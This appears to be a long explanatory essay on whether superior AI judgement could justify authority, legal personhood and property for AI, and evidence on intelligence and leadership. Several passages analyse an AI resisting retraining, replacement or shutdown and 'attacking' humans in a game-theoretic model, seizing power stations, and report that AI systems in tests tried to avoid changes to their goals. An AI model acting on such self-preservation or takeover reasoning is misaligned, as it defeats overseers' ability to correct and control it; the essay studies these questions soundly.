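Better judgement may seem more relevant to authority, since ruling largely means making decisions. Suppose a country has an AI adviser that is right about public policy more often than any parliament. The most promising argument for obeying it comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose *The Problem of Authority* defends a "service conception" on which authority exists to serve the people under it. On this view, authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their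 own judgement. For example, a driver who doesn't want to crash may do better to obey the speed limit on an unfamiliar mountain road than to guess how sharp the bends are.

Under the service conception, the reasons must be the people's own, so a brilliant machine that pursued some other goal would have no authority. Raz adds that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. A machine might pick better spouses for people than they would pick themselves, but most people would still want to choose for themselves.

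Even an adviser with an excellent overall record might not meet these conditions everywhere. Suppose parliament faces 100 questions, of which 80 are about how to achieve agreed aims and 20 are about what the aims should be:

| Who decides | Right about means (of 80) | Right about aims (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| The adviser | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| The adviser on means, parliament on aims | 76 | 14 | 90 |

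The adviser is right far more often than parliament, but people would do worse if they obeyed it about aims. If it were better about aims too, Raz's argument would support obeying it on every question except those where deciding for ourselves was more important than deciding correctly. The case for democracy would then depend on how many political questions are, like marriage, ones we should decide for ourselves even if we decide worse. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception can't fully explain democratic authority, because democratic decisions may bind people for reasons other than the quality of their results.

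The philosopher Stephen Darwall, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), objects that the benefits of obedience are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A woman who would save more for retirement by following her sister's instructions would be wise to follow them, but her sister has no right to her obedience. Ignoring the AI adviser might likewise be foolish without being morally wrong. The objection is weaker when people need to act together. In a flood, an evacuation may work only if everyone follows the same instructions, and a driver who goes the wrong way endangers the rest. But she owes this obedience to the other drivers, and her duty would be just as strong if the instructions came from a competent mayor.

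People also need a way to know whether the adviser is reliable. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's authority can be justified only if it makes up for its subjects' shortcomings, and only if much the same shortcomings wouldn't also undermine a policy of obeying the expert. Someone who can't tell a good economic policy from a bad one may be no better at telling a good AI economist from a bad one. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) similarly reads Raz's account as depending on people's ability to assess an authority's record, and doubts that they could assess the record of one radically more intelligent than they are.

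This matters less where results are as easy to check as a rain forecast. For example, a voter who knows nothing about hydrology can tell whether the adviser's flood barriers held.

### Knowing best and being boss

The philosopher David Estlund gives the best-known reply to the claim that those who know most should rule. Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) has his short version: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more of them than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. A doctor knows best what treatment a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so it needs some other justification, and expertise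 alone doesn't provide one.

In the same debate on Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reply to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". But Estlund doesn't think that numbers or fairness are enough either. A coin toss would treat everyone equally, since nobody could influence the result, but nobody wants to choose governments that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty not to free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, but he would have no such duty if the court had decided the verdict at random. A procedure therefore has to be reasonably good at finding the right answer, but it doesn't have to be the best possible.

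Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, also starts from juries, and he tries to defend epistocracy without committing the fallacy Estlund describes. He argues that a jury that convicts a man while ignoring the evidence wrongs him even if he is guilty, because people should not lose their liberty through an incompetent decision. Ignorant or prejudiced voters, he argues, wrong their fellow citizens in the same way. He would restrict the vote to competent citizens, perhaps by an exam. He claims only that incompetence is a good reason not to let someone rule, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule.

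How Brennan's argument applies to superhuman AI depends on whether competence is an absolute or a relative standard. If it is absolute, a well-informed voter remains competent however able AI becomes, and the argument gives AI no claim to power. But standards of competence often rise. A doctor who treated pneumonia today with the best methods of 1920 would be negligent, because antibiotics now exist. If a reliable AI adviser existed, a parliament that ignored it might be negligent in the same way. That would be a strong reason for parliament to consult the adviser, and perhaps to justify every departure from its advice. It wouldn't justify putting the adviser in charge, because Brennan's principle is a ground only for disqualifying rulers, not for appointing them. The principle also requires rulers to be morally reasonable, and a good record on economic forecasts would not show that an AI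 was.

### Whether people could accept the machine's rule

Estlund's other main requirement is that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He discounts objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule others, but a person can be wrong and still qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will, a government could not appeal to Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

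Brennan accepts this requirement and admits that epistocracy seems to violate it. Reasonable people would disagree about what a voter exam should cover, since one might consider economics essential while another cared mainly about civil liberties. They could also fear that those who passed had biases the exam didn't measure. Brennan still thinks a restricted electorate would be less unjust than an incompetent one. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objection would defeat every plausible political system, including democracy, because reasonable people object to all of them. A democrat can reply that equal votes at least don't require citizens to agree on which of them are superior.

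The AI adviser would raise the same disagreements as the exam. Somebody would have to decide which of its successes mattered most, and it might have a bias that no test had found. But Estlund's theory does not rule it out forever. He allows that some procedures may be more accurate than democracy, and defends democracy as the most accurate of those that are generally acceptable. If the adviser became acceptable to every qualified point of view, his theory would seem to favour it over parliament.

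Whether the adviser's decisions are enforced also matters. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) considers two objections to letting experts, rather than the public, choose the values of AI systems: that this gives some people illegitimate authority over others, and that it leads to illegitimate coercion. The paper finds the coercion objection more promising, though it succeeds only if an AI's values can coerce its users. An adviser that only publishes its opinions doesn't coerce anyone, but that changes if the police enforce those opinions.

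Other requirements don't depend on how often the adviser is right. Liberal theories commonly require governments to give public reasons for what they do, and *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) describes the most powerful AI systems as so inscrutable that it is very hard to see how they could meet this standard. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Rost discusses, holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, even an AI ruler that never made a mistake would dominate its subjects unless they could effectively challenge it.

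Rost tests a superintelligent ruler with limited powers against six requirements and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Better institutions might limit the scope of its authority and make the system more resilient, but Rost thinks solving the problems of public reasons and domination would require new political theory. This conclusion depends on the intelligence gap being so large that people can't follow the ruler's reasoning or judge its conduct. An adviser that was simply right more often than parliament might still be able to explain its reasoning to people.

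*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that authority should be conditional, so that people can withdraw it, but that few people would feel qualified to resist the judgement of an AI they believed to be superintelligent. They might never dare to dismiss it, even if they kept the right to do so.

Superior judgement supports a right to command only if several other conditions hold. The machine must be better at the particular questions it decides, including any moral ones, and it must help the people it governs do what they have reason to do. Those people need evidence of this that they can assess. If Estlund is right, its rule must also be acceptable to people who reasonably doubt that it knows best, and if Pettit is right, the people it governs must be able to stop it. A parliament might meet all of these conditions by voting to follow the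 machine's advice on flood defences for five years, with the power to repeal the law at any time, but the machine's authority would then come from parliament's vote.

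## Whether AI should have legal personhood and property

A parliament could also make a machine a legal person without first deciding whether it deserved to be one. Companies are legal persons, although nobody thinks they feel pain, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person too. Lawmakers usually grant this status to solve a practical problem, so they might grant it to fairly stupid AI systems or refuse it to brilliant ones.

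### A bundle of rights

Legal personhood is a bundle of separate rights, and the law often grants some of them without the rest. In most democracies the bundles look roughly like this:

| Right | Adult citizen | Ten-year-old | Resident foreigner | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make binding contracts | Yes | Very few | Yes | Yes |
| Sue for damage | Yes | Through an adult | Yes | Yes |
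| Go on existing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote for the national government | Yes | No | Usually not | No |

Ability explains only a little of who has which legal rights. Children can't take out mortgages because their judgement is immature, but a company can, even though it has no judgement apart from that of the people who run it. A foreign professor of politics may know far more about an election than the citizens who vote in it, but usually can't vote.

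The row about existence shows the difference between natural and juristic persons. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) explains that no state may revoke a natural person's fundamental rights, but states create companies and may dissolve them. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which opposes AI personhood, traces this distinction to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in about 1250 that a monastery could hold certain rights as a fictional person. Because a monastery had no soul, its rights differed in kind from those of a human being.

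The law could in principle recognize an AI system as a natural person because of what the system is, or as a juristic person because somebody finds that useful. The system's moral status would matter a great deal in the first case.

### Making a robot pay

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused. This status could help a victim who found it hard to show that anyone had been at fault because the robot had learned its behaviour from experience. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

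*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, describes problems with making AI systems legal persons. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the accidents it caused, and victims would get no compensation if the car had no assets. Engineers could build autonomy into their products and then disclaim control of them. The paper also points out that AI systems can take part in commerce without being legal persons.

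A law could require every such car to hold a million euros of its own to compensate victims. But the money would have to come from the manufacturer or the owner, so the result would be much the same as compulsory insurance, which doesn't require electronic personhood.

### Why humans and AI might each strike first

A more ambitious argument for AI rights is that granting them would make people safer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), published in the Virginia Law Review, proposes letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Their argument depends only on how AI behaves, not on whether it is conscious.

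They consider an AI system that has goals people don't share, reasons strategically, and is roughly as capable as humans, though it could be considerably more or less so. Under current law, it belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company has a strong reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI has an equally strong reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve its goals after being replaced. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will help the company, so the AI has to plan for opposition from many people besides its owner.

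Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. "Attack" has a broad meaning here. Humans attack by switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side has reason to attack thoroughly, because an opponent who survived would retaliate. The payoffs are as follows:

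| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing if it doesn't. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. So the AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

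Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because it already expects humans to delete it if they can. Similarly, a burglar who faces execution for burglary has nothing more to lose by killing the witness.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers have an advantage over defenders and that a successful attacker gains a lot. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, neither side would want to disturb a peace worth 3,000, and the problem would mostly be trust. They acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model doesn't fit an AI that people can switch off at will. It describes a dangerous middle period, and nobody knows how long that would last or whether the payoffs would look like these.

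### Protection without freedom

The obvious remedy is to promise not to delete the AI. Salib and Goldstein model a law that protects AI systems from the worst treatment but lets their owners make them work all day. An owner who could no longer delete an old system might still starve it by giving nearly all its computers to a successor. Humans now choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it:

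| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

This produces a kind of peace. An exploited AI gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. Humans get more from exploiting it than from leaving it alone, so they keep exploiting it. But if they left it alone, the AI would do best by attacking them.

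The peace is also fragile. It lasts only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. In the original game, humans got 5,000 from a one-sided attack, which was enough. If they had got 3,999, no amount of protection could have satisfied both sides.

Salib and Goldstein add that the AI would have reason to doubt the promise. Humans would lose whatever they gave it under this law, so they would always be tempted to take it back. If humans expected AI to become much stronger, they might also prefer to fight while they could still win.

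This is a serious problem for the view that a ban on cruelty to AI would also keep people safe. The ban could still be justified, because if a system can suffer, people may owe it protection even if that makes them slightly less safe, as they do with prisoners.

### How trade could make peace pay

Contracts are a large part of the reason people who want different things can trade. Salib and Goldstein imagine a buyer and a seller who cannot sue. Each would like to end up with both the goods and the money, so neither dares to go first. Each gets a payoff of 1, when a sale would have given each 3. If a court can make a cheat pay compensation and costs, cheating is no longer profitable, and the sale goes ahead.

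An AI could use contracts in the same way. It might design a vaccine in exchange for some hours on a company's computers, to use for its own projects. It couldn't sign a believable contract not to overthrow humanity, because if it broke the contract, there might be no courts left to enforce it. But ordinary courts could enforce thousands of small deals like the one for the vaccine.

An AI would need other rights for its contracts to be useful. If it couldn't own anything, it would lose its computer time as soon as its owner wanted it back. Salib and Goldstein give an example from early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly being Jews. Lenders couldn't recover their money from a merchant in prison, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The AI would also need to be able to sue anyone who damaged it,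 or people could get what they wanted by threatening to damage it.

A successful attack is worth 5,000 but happens only once, while a trade is worth 3 to each side and can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. So if both sides expect to trade at least that often, each does better by keeping the peace.

This result leaves out impatience and bad luck. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including them would generally just mean that more trades were needed to make cooperation worth more than attacking. But it could mean that no number of trades was enough. Suppose that after each trade there is a one in a thousand chance that trading stops for good. The whole series is then worth 3,000 on average, however long it might have lasted, which is less than attacking is worth. With these payoffs, cooperation is worth more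 only if the chance of stopping is below about one in 1,667. This is less worrying if AI systems and people make millions of deals, or if each deal is worth much more than 3, but it shows that peace through trade requires trade to be both valuable and reliable.

It also requires trust. Once trade is worth more than war, each side wants to trade if the other will, but still wants to attack if the other is about to attack. Suppose each side must choose at the start between a long trading relationship and an attack:

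| Value of the trading relationship to each side | How sure each must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

A little suspicion is enough to start a war if trade is only slightly better than conquest, but each side can accept quite a large risk if trade is worth twice as much. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights would help even if it didn't change the payoffs, because it would show the systems that humans intended to trade.

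The evidence from human history that trade promotes peace is encouraging but mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite a count of studies in which about twice as many linked trade with peace as with conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914. And in all these cases both sides were human, so neither could expect the other to become a thousand times more capable within a few years.

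### When AI needs people less

Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to answer the objection that the argument fails once AI does every job better than people do. Suppose Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires Betty, even though Betty is slower.

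An AI that only wanted to discover prime numbers might hire people for the same reason. It could maintain its computers better than they could, but any chips it used to control repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. On this view, a more capable AI may have more to gain from trade, because its time is worth more.

This depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can employ them without giving up many chips. But people do need energy. If the AI is short of energy, keeping a technician alive uses some of the energy it needs, and it would do better to repair its own machines and take the power stations. Salib and Goldstein admit that the case for rights would then fail. The same could happen with land. Horses could still pull carts after the lorry was invented, but for most owners the work was no longer worth the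 price of the hay.

Even an AI with no use for human labour might prefer to avoid a destructive war. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect to end up with 40 percent, so both would prefer any peaceful deal that gave them more. The first row below is their example, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to a stronger AI.

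| AI's chance of winning | Resources the war destroys | AI's average share after a war | Human share under a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% to 2% |

So both sides would always prefer some deal to war, but humans' share of it shrinks as the AI becomes stronger. At the bottom of the table, peace is still possible, but humans have lost nearly everything. They might still live very well if the economy had grown enough, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

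Giving AI systems property could also help them gain power, because they could spend their earnings on more computers, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make little difference to most systems, because a weak AI poses no great threat and one strong enough to defeat humanity easily will do as it likes with or without rights. They think that for the systems in between, rights are more likely to prevent a war than to cause one. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and they would make other rights conditional on the systems not becoming more dangerous. They leave open whether AI should vote, noting that foreign companies do business in many countries without voting in any.

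Those limits are sensible but hard to enforce. An AI with a bank account could pay a person to rent computers for it, and inspectors would have to detect the arrangement. Forecasts of AI's progress could also undermine cooperation. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation emerges in their model only if the number of rounds is not fixed in advance. Suppose everyone believed that by 2040 AI would no longer gain anything from trade. Humans would then have a reason to attack in 2039, so AI would have a reason to attack in 2038. Nobody will know the date that precisely, but a widespread belief that it was near could still weaken cooperation.

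The proposal therefore works best if there is a long period in which AI is strong enough to be dangerous but still needs something from people. If that period is short, property rights may only make AI richer before its peace with people ends.

### Argentina's companies without employees

Argentina's government has proposed something that sounds similar, mainly to attract investment. In a Financial Times article in June 2026, President Javier Milei announced a bill to create "non-human corporations". He described companies without human employees in which AI agents or robots would use their own judgement in unpredictable environments, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported on 3 July. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that giving AI too much power might make companies less accountable.

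The bill is more modest than the announcement. Article 14, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, an Argentine news report, defines an "automated company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and doesn't need employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. If its systems cause damage, the company must pay out of its own assets. But the lawyers CNA interviewed said the company would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would still have to supervise the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said such companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

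Under this bill, the legal person is the company rather than the AI, so the AI would have no right to the company's money. It could still have real authority, depending on how the administrator behaved. An administrator who approved each decision within seconds would be in the same position as the doctor with the bed rankings.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the government's plan for automated companies before a Senate committee on 24 June. La Nación's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* reports that he saw no reason to think such companies would be less safe, and noted that people trust Google Maps every day. He said they would be liable in the same way as ordinary companies, and that lawmakers could change the rules as problems appeared. He had earlier compared the plan to Ireland's success in attracting foreign firms,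 according to MDZ's *El Gobierno redobla la apuesta en el Congreso*. Martín Soria, an opposition senator, asked how companies that didn't use human labour could help the country develop.

Sturzenegger's answer only partly meets Harari's objection, because someone would be liable, but perhaps not for enough of the damage. Suppose an automated trading company has assets of $100,000. It has a 99 percent chance of making $50,000 this year, and a 1 percent chance of making nothing and doing $10 million of damage. On average it earns $49,500 and does $100,000 of damage, so the world would be better off without it. But the company can't lose more than its $100,000, and a 1 percent chance of that costs the owners only $1,000 on average, so they will still want to run it.

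Human owners can already abuse limited liability this way, but an automated company, like the firms Patel expects, would also have no employees to object. If the law required the company to insure against the full $10 million, the premium would be around $100,000 and the business would close.

In *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, a report for the news agency EFE on 27 September, Pessarini notes that Emiliano Kargieman, the businessman whose academic paper inspired the bill, had proposed such protections: supervisory bodies, insurance, a human committee that shared liability, and a switch to turn the system off. The bill doesn't specify them. Owners could still lose their personal wealth and be prosecuted if the damage was intentional, but Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Pessarini that intent would be hard to prove when an algorithm had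 made the decision. In late September the bill was still in committee.

CNA also quoted a spokesperson for the president's office as saying that no company had yet committed any investment in connection with the bill. The government wanted companies to register and pay tax in Argentina. The case shows that a country can come close to giving AI the use of legal personhood without anyone arguing that AI has earned it.

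### The fear of a "rights monster"

Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argue against both routes to personhood in *The Rights Monster*, published in early December 2026.

Hoel and Aguirre tie natural personhood to a particular kind of consciousness, that of a single subject who lasts over time and whose experiences can be good or bad. They think the design of current AI systems makes them unlikely to be conscious at all. Even if these systems were conscious, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, because the systems behave more like swarms than individuals. For example, a chatbot may be holding a million conversations at once, each of which ends within minutes. It is hard to say which of these would be the person, or whether closing a window would end that person's life.

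This is a good argument about chatbots, but it may not apply to later systems. A developer could build a robot with one body and a memory that lasted for decades, and the objection about swarms would not apply to it. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) take a stronger position in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, arguing that machines are not the kind of thing to which people can grant or deny rights. If they are right, better engineering would not change that, although the law already grants rights to companies and at least one river.

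Hoel and Aguirre oppose juristic personhood, arguing that almost any right given to AI would lead to others, until humans had lost control. Hoel (2026) summarizes the reasons in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*. People see human qualities in AI much more easily than in a company, and AI can argue for its own rights. If AI systems could vote, their copies would soon outvote humans, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example. In the United States, companies have spent centuries acquiring rights that people have, such as the right to spend money to influence elections, and an AI in charge of a company could use all of those rights.

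The history of companies supports part of this, since their rights grew well beyond what a medieval monastery needed. But companies still can't vote, and foreigners have owned property for generations without automatically becoming citizens, so people can grant some rights without granting the rest. The stronger point is that companies have always needed humans to argue for them, while a persuasive AI could make its own case to every voter separately. Grace's worry about machines that claim to be a suffering minority applies here too.

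*Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos*, a BBC Mundo article carried by Prensa Libre, reports on a September 2026 essay by Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. He wrote that a false belief in conscious AI would shake the foundations of society. He also thinks that systems trained to believe they have feelings and rights could become harder to control, to the point of threatening civilisation. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to forbid repeated cruelty towards its Claude models, on the grounds that some AI systems might be conscious.

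Suleyman's prediction about voters is easier to believe than his prediction about training, because people have defended the rights of things that communicate much less than AI systems do. The prediction about training is uncertain, because AI systems may resist people without believing that they have rights. As Salib and Goldstein note, existing systems have already tried in tests to avoid changes to their goals, and having a goal was enough to make them do so. Believing that they have rights might make AI systems resist more, or it might give them a lawful way to complain. Prensa Libre found experts on both sides.

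Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, regard the debate about AI consciousness as a proxy for the debate about legal protection. They argue that no test can show that a machine is conscious unless people first agree how to interpret it, so the question will always be open to dispute. If they are right, scientists can't simply tell a court that an AI deserves rights. Hoel and Aguirre recommend building AI from "qualiaphobic" networks, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that refusing it rights doesn't wrong a conscious being. But if tests for consciousness are always disputable, it will also be hard to prove that a network is qualiaphobic.

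Their other recommendations avoid this problem. Natural persons would have to control AI systems, and every system would have to be registered and keep records of its decisions that a court could read. A victim could then find the person responsible, which is roughly what critics wanted from the Argentine bill. These rules would be worth having even if the question of AI rights never arose.

### Rights with an off-switch

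Several prominent people oppose rights for AI because they think rights would stop humans from switching it off. Heather Alexander of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship and Jonathan Simon, who teaches philosophy at the Université de Montréal, answer them in an October 2026 paper. They ask what American law should do if somebody builds an AI system that qualifies for rights. They don't recommend building one, and they don't want rights for today's systems.

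A state can dissolve a company, so it could also shut down an AI system that had a company's legal status. The problem arises only if the system has the status of a natural person, whose right to exist no government may revoke. Alexander and Simon solve this by distinguishing an off-switch, which suspends the system and stores everything needed to restart it, from a kill-switch, which deletes it permanently. They argue that the law could require every such system to have an off-switch and undergo regular safety reviews.

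People have a right to liberty, but the police can arrest a suspect before a trial, and a health authority can quarantine someone who has done nothing wrong. The law weighs the detained person's rights against other people's safety and lets that person challenge the decision. An AI that showed signs of becoming dangerous could likewise be suspended within seconds and given a hearing later. Suspension would be gentler than prison in one respect, because the AI wouldn't experience the time it spent suspended.

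Alexander and Simon also think that rights could make it easier to switch off an AI system. Switching off a system without rights takes less paperwork, but the system may fight back if it expects to be deleted. They suggest that most security officers would rather bring in a cooperative suspect than clear a minefield in a hailstorm, even though mines have no rights.

This answers the claim that rights and an off-switch are legally incompatible, but it is less certain that the AI would cooperate. In Salib and Goldstein's game, shutting down an AI counts as an attack because it stops the AI from pursuing its goal. An AI that wanted to protect a forest would gain little from resuming work after the loggers had finished, so it would have to trust people to switch it back on in time. If its reviewers never found it safe, it would stay in storage indefinitely, which would stop it from pursuing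 its goal just as deletion would.

Even a perfectly working off-switch would leave some of the danger. A rich AI could buy newspapers, fund campaigns and employ half a city without breaking any law, and safety reviewers would have no grounds to suspend it. The off-switch is for emergencies, so protecting people from lawful dominance would require limits on wealth and political spending, which many countries struggle to impose on human billionaires.

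### Bans on AI personhood

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibited AI personhood in 2026. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to the natural environment, animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to recognise AI, plants, land, the weather or astronomical objects as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further, proposing to declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

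None of these laws makes an exception for AI above some level of intelligence. Utah would deny personhood even to a system that discovered new theorems. The laws could also miss the route that worries Hoel most, because a ban on AI personhood doesn't obviously prevent an AI from running a company, which is a legal person. The Ohio bill would close that gap, but according to Hoel and Aguirre, Delaware is exploring a kind of company that an AI agent could run entirely by itself. Hoel expects such proposals to be actively debated in 2027.

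A state can fear AI and still want the business it brings. CNA names Utah and Texas among the states that have set up special legal frameworks for companies to experiment with AI.

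## Does intelligence bring power among people and between societies?

More intelligent people are slightly more likely to lead. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in intelligence therefore account for about 7 percent (0.27 squared) of the variation in leadership. Of two people picked at random, the more intelligent would be the better leader about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if intelligence and leadership were unrelated.

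Even 0.27 may be slightly too high. It includes a correction for studies that tested only a narrow range of people, such as managers whom a company had already selected. Without that correction, the correlation is 0.21, or about 4 percent of the variation. The correlation was also higher when researchers relied on impressions of a person's intelligence than when they used a written test, perhaps because people assume that leaders are intelligent. When researchers measured intelligence with a test and other people judged the leader's effectiveness, the correlation was only 0.17, or 3 percent of the variation.

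### Chief executives and politicians

People who run large organisations are more useful to study than well-liked team leaders, who may have very little power. Sweden has unusually good data on them because its armed forces used to test the intelligence of nearly every man at about 18, long before any of them had power that could have affected the results.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the tests of 1.3 million men to their later careers. About 26,000 of them became chief executives. The table shows how the median head of a large company, one with assets of at least $1.3 billion, had compared with other men at 18:

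| Trait at 18 | Share of men he exceeded |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Psychologist's rating of maturity, energy and emotional stability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |

The cleverest 4 percent of men held 17 percent of these chief executive jobs, about four times their share, but everyone else held the other 83 percent. The psychologist's rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the intelligence test did. Height helped too, and Adams and colleagues calculated that an extra ten centimetres was worth about as much as nine IQ points.

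Among the chief executives, the three traits together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in company size and 9 percent in pay. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. Many were doctors or engineers who may never have wanted the job, but even among men in corporate management, over a hundred had a better combination for every one who ran a large company. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, connections and luck may explain much of the rest.

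Elected politicians are similar. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same military tests and found that ability rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. The average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and the average member of parliament scored 0.84 above, higher than about 80 percent of men. On most IQ tests, a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) is 15 points, so these gaps equal about 10 and 13 points.

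Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings to test whether family money and contacts explain why politicians have higher cognitive scores than the general population. The gap between politicians and their siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population, so family privilege can't be the main explanation. Doctors, rather than politicians, had the highest cognitive scores in the study. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but they had some of the lowest scores for leadership.

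Intelligence may matter more for using power than for getting it. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.55 between American presidents' estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance, which would explain 30 percent of the variation in ratings. Yet the presidents with the highest estimated intelligence entered office with the narrowest victories. The sample has only 41 presidents, none of whom took an IQ test for the study, and a scholar who admires a president's record may also overestimate his intelligence. If the pattern is real, voters chose presidents mostly for other reasons but benefited when they chose an intelligent one.

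### Why a leader might be too clever

Dean Simonton, who co-wrote that paper, had proposed in 1985 that people prefer leaders who are cleverer than they are, but not too much cleverer. In his theory, a leader gains support from people who are somewhat less intelligent but can still follow the leader's argument. People whose intelligence is more than about one standard deviation below the leader's can't follow it, while people more intelligent than the leader can see faults in the argument and become critics.

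In a group with an average IQ of 100, the theory works out like this:

| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | Can outthink the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16% |
| 115 | 34% | 16% | 18% |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 135 | 8% | 1% | 7% |
| 145 | 2% | Under 1% | 2% |

In a group with an average IQ of 100, the best IQ for a leader is about 118. A leader with an IQ of 145 has almost nobody who understands the plan, although such a leader also has almost no critics.

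Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. About eight people rated each manager, mainly subordinates but also colleagues and bosses. The subordinates probably had an average IQ of about 106, so the theory predicted that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of 124. Ratings peaked at about 120, a difference within the margin of error, and managers with an IQ of 128 were rated lower than those at the peak.

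This evidence is weaker than it looks. The fall in ratings depends on the managers above the peak, probably about 40 of the 171 who took the intelligence test. The results also did not support the theory's prediction that very clever managers would score higher on bad styles of leadership, such as avoiding decisions. The raters judged how managers seemed to behave, not what they achieved. Antonakis and colleagues expect the best IQ to be much higher for chief executives, whose jobs depend more on solving problems than on getting along with a team.

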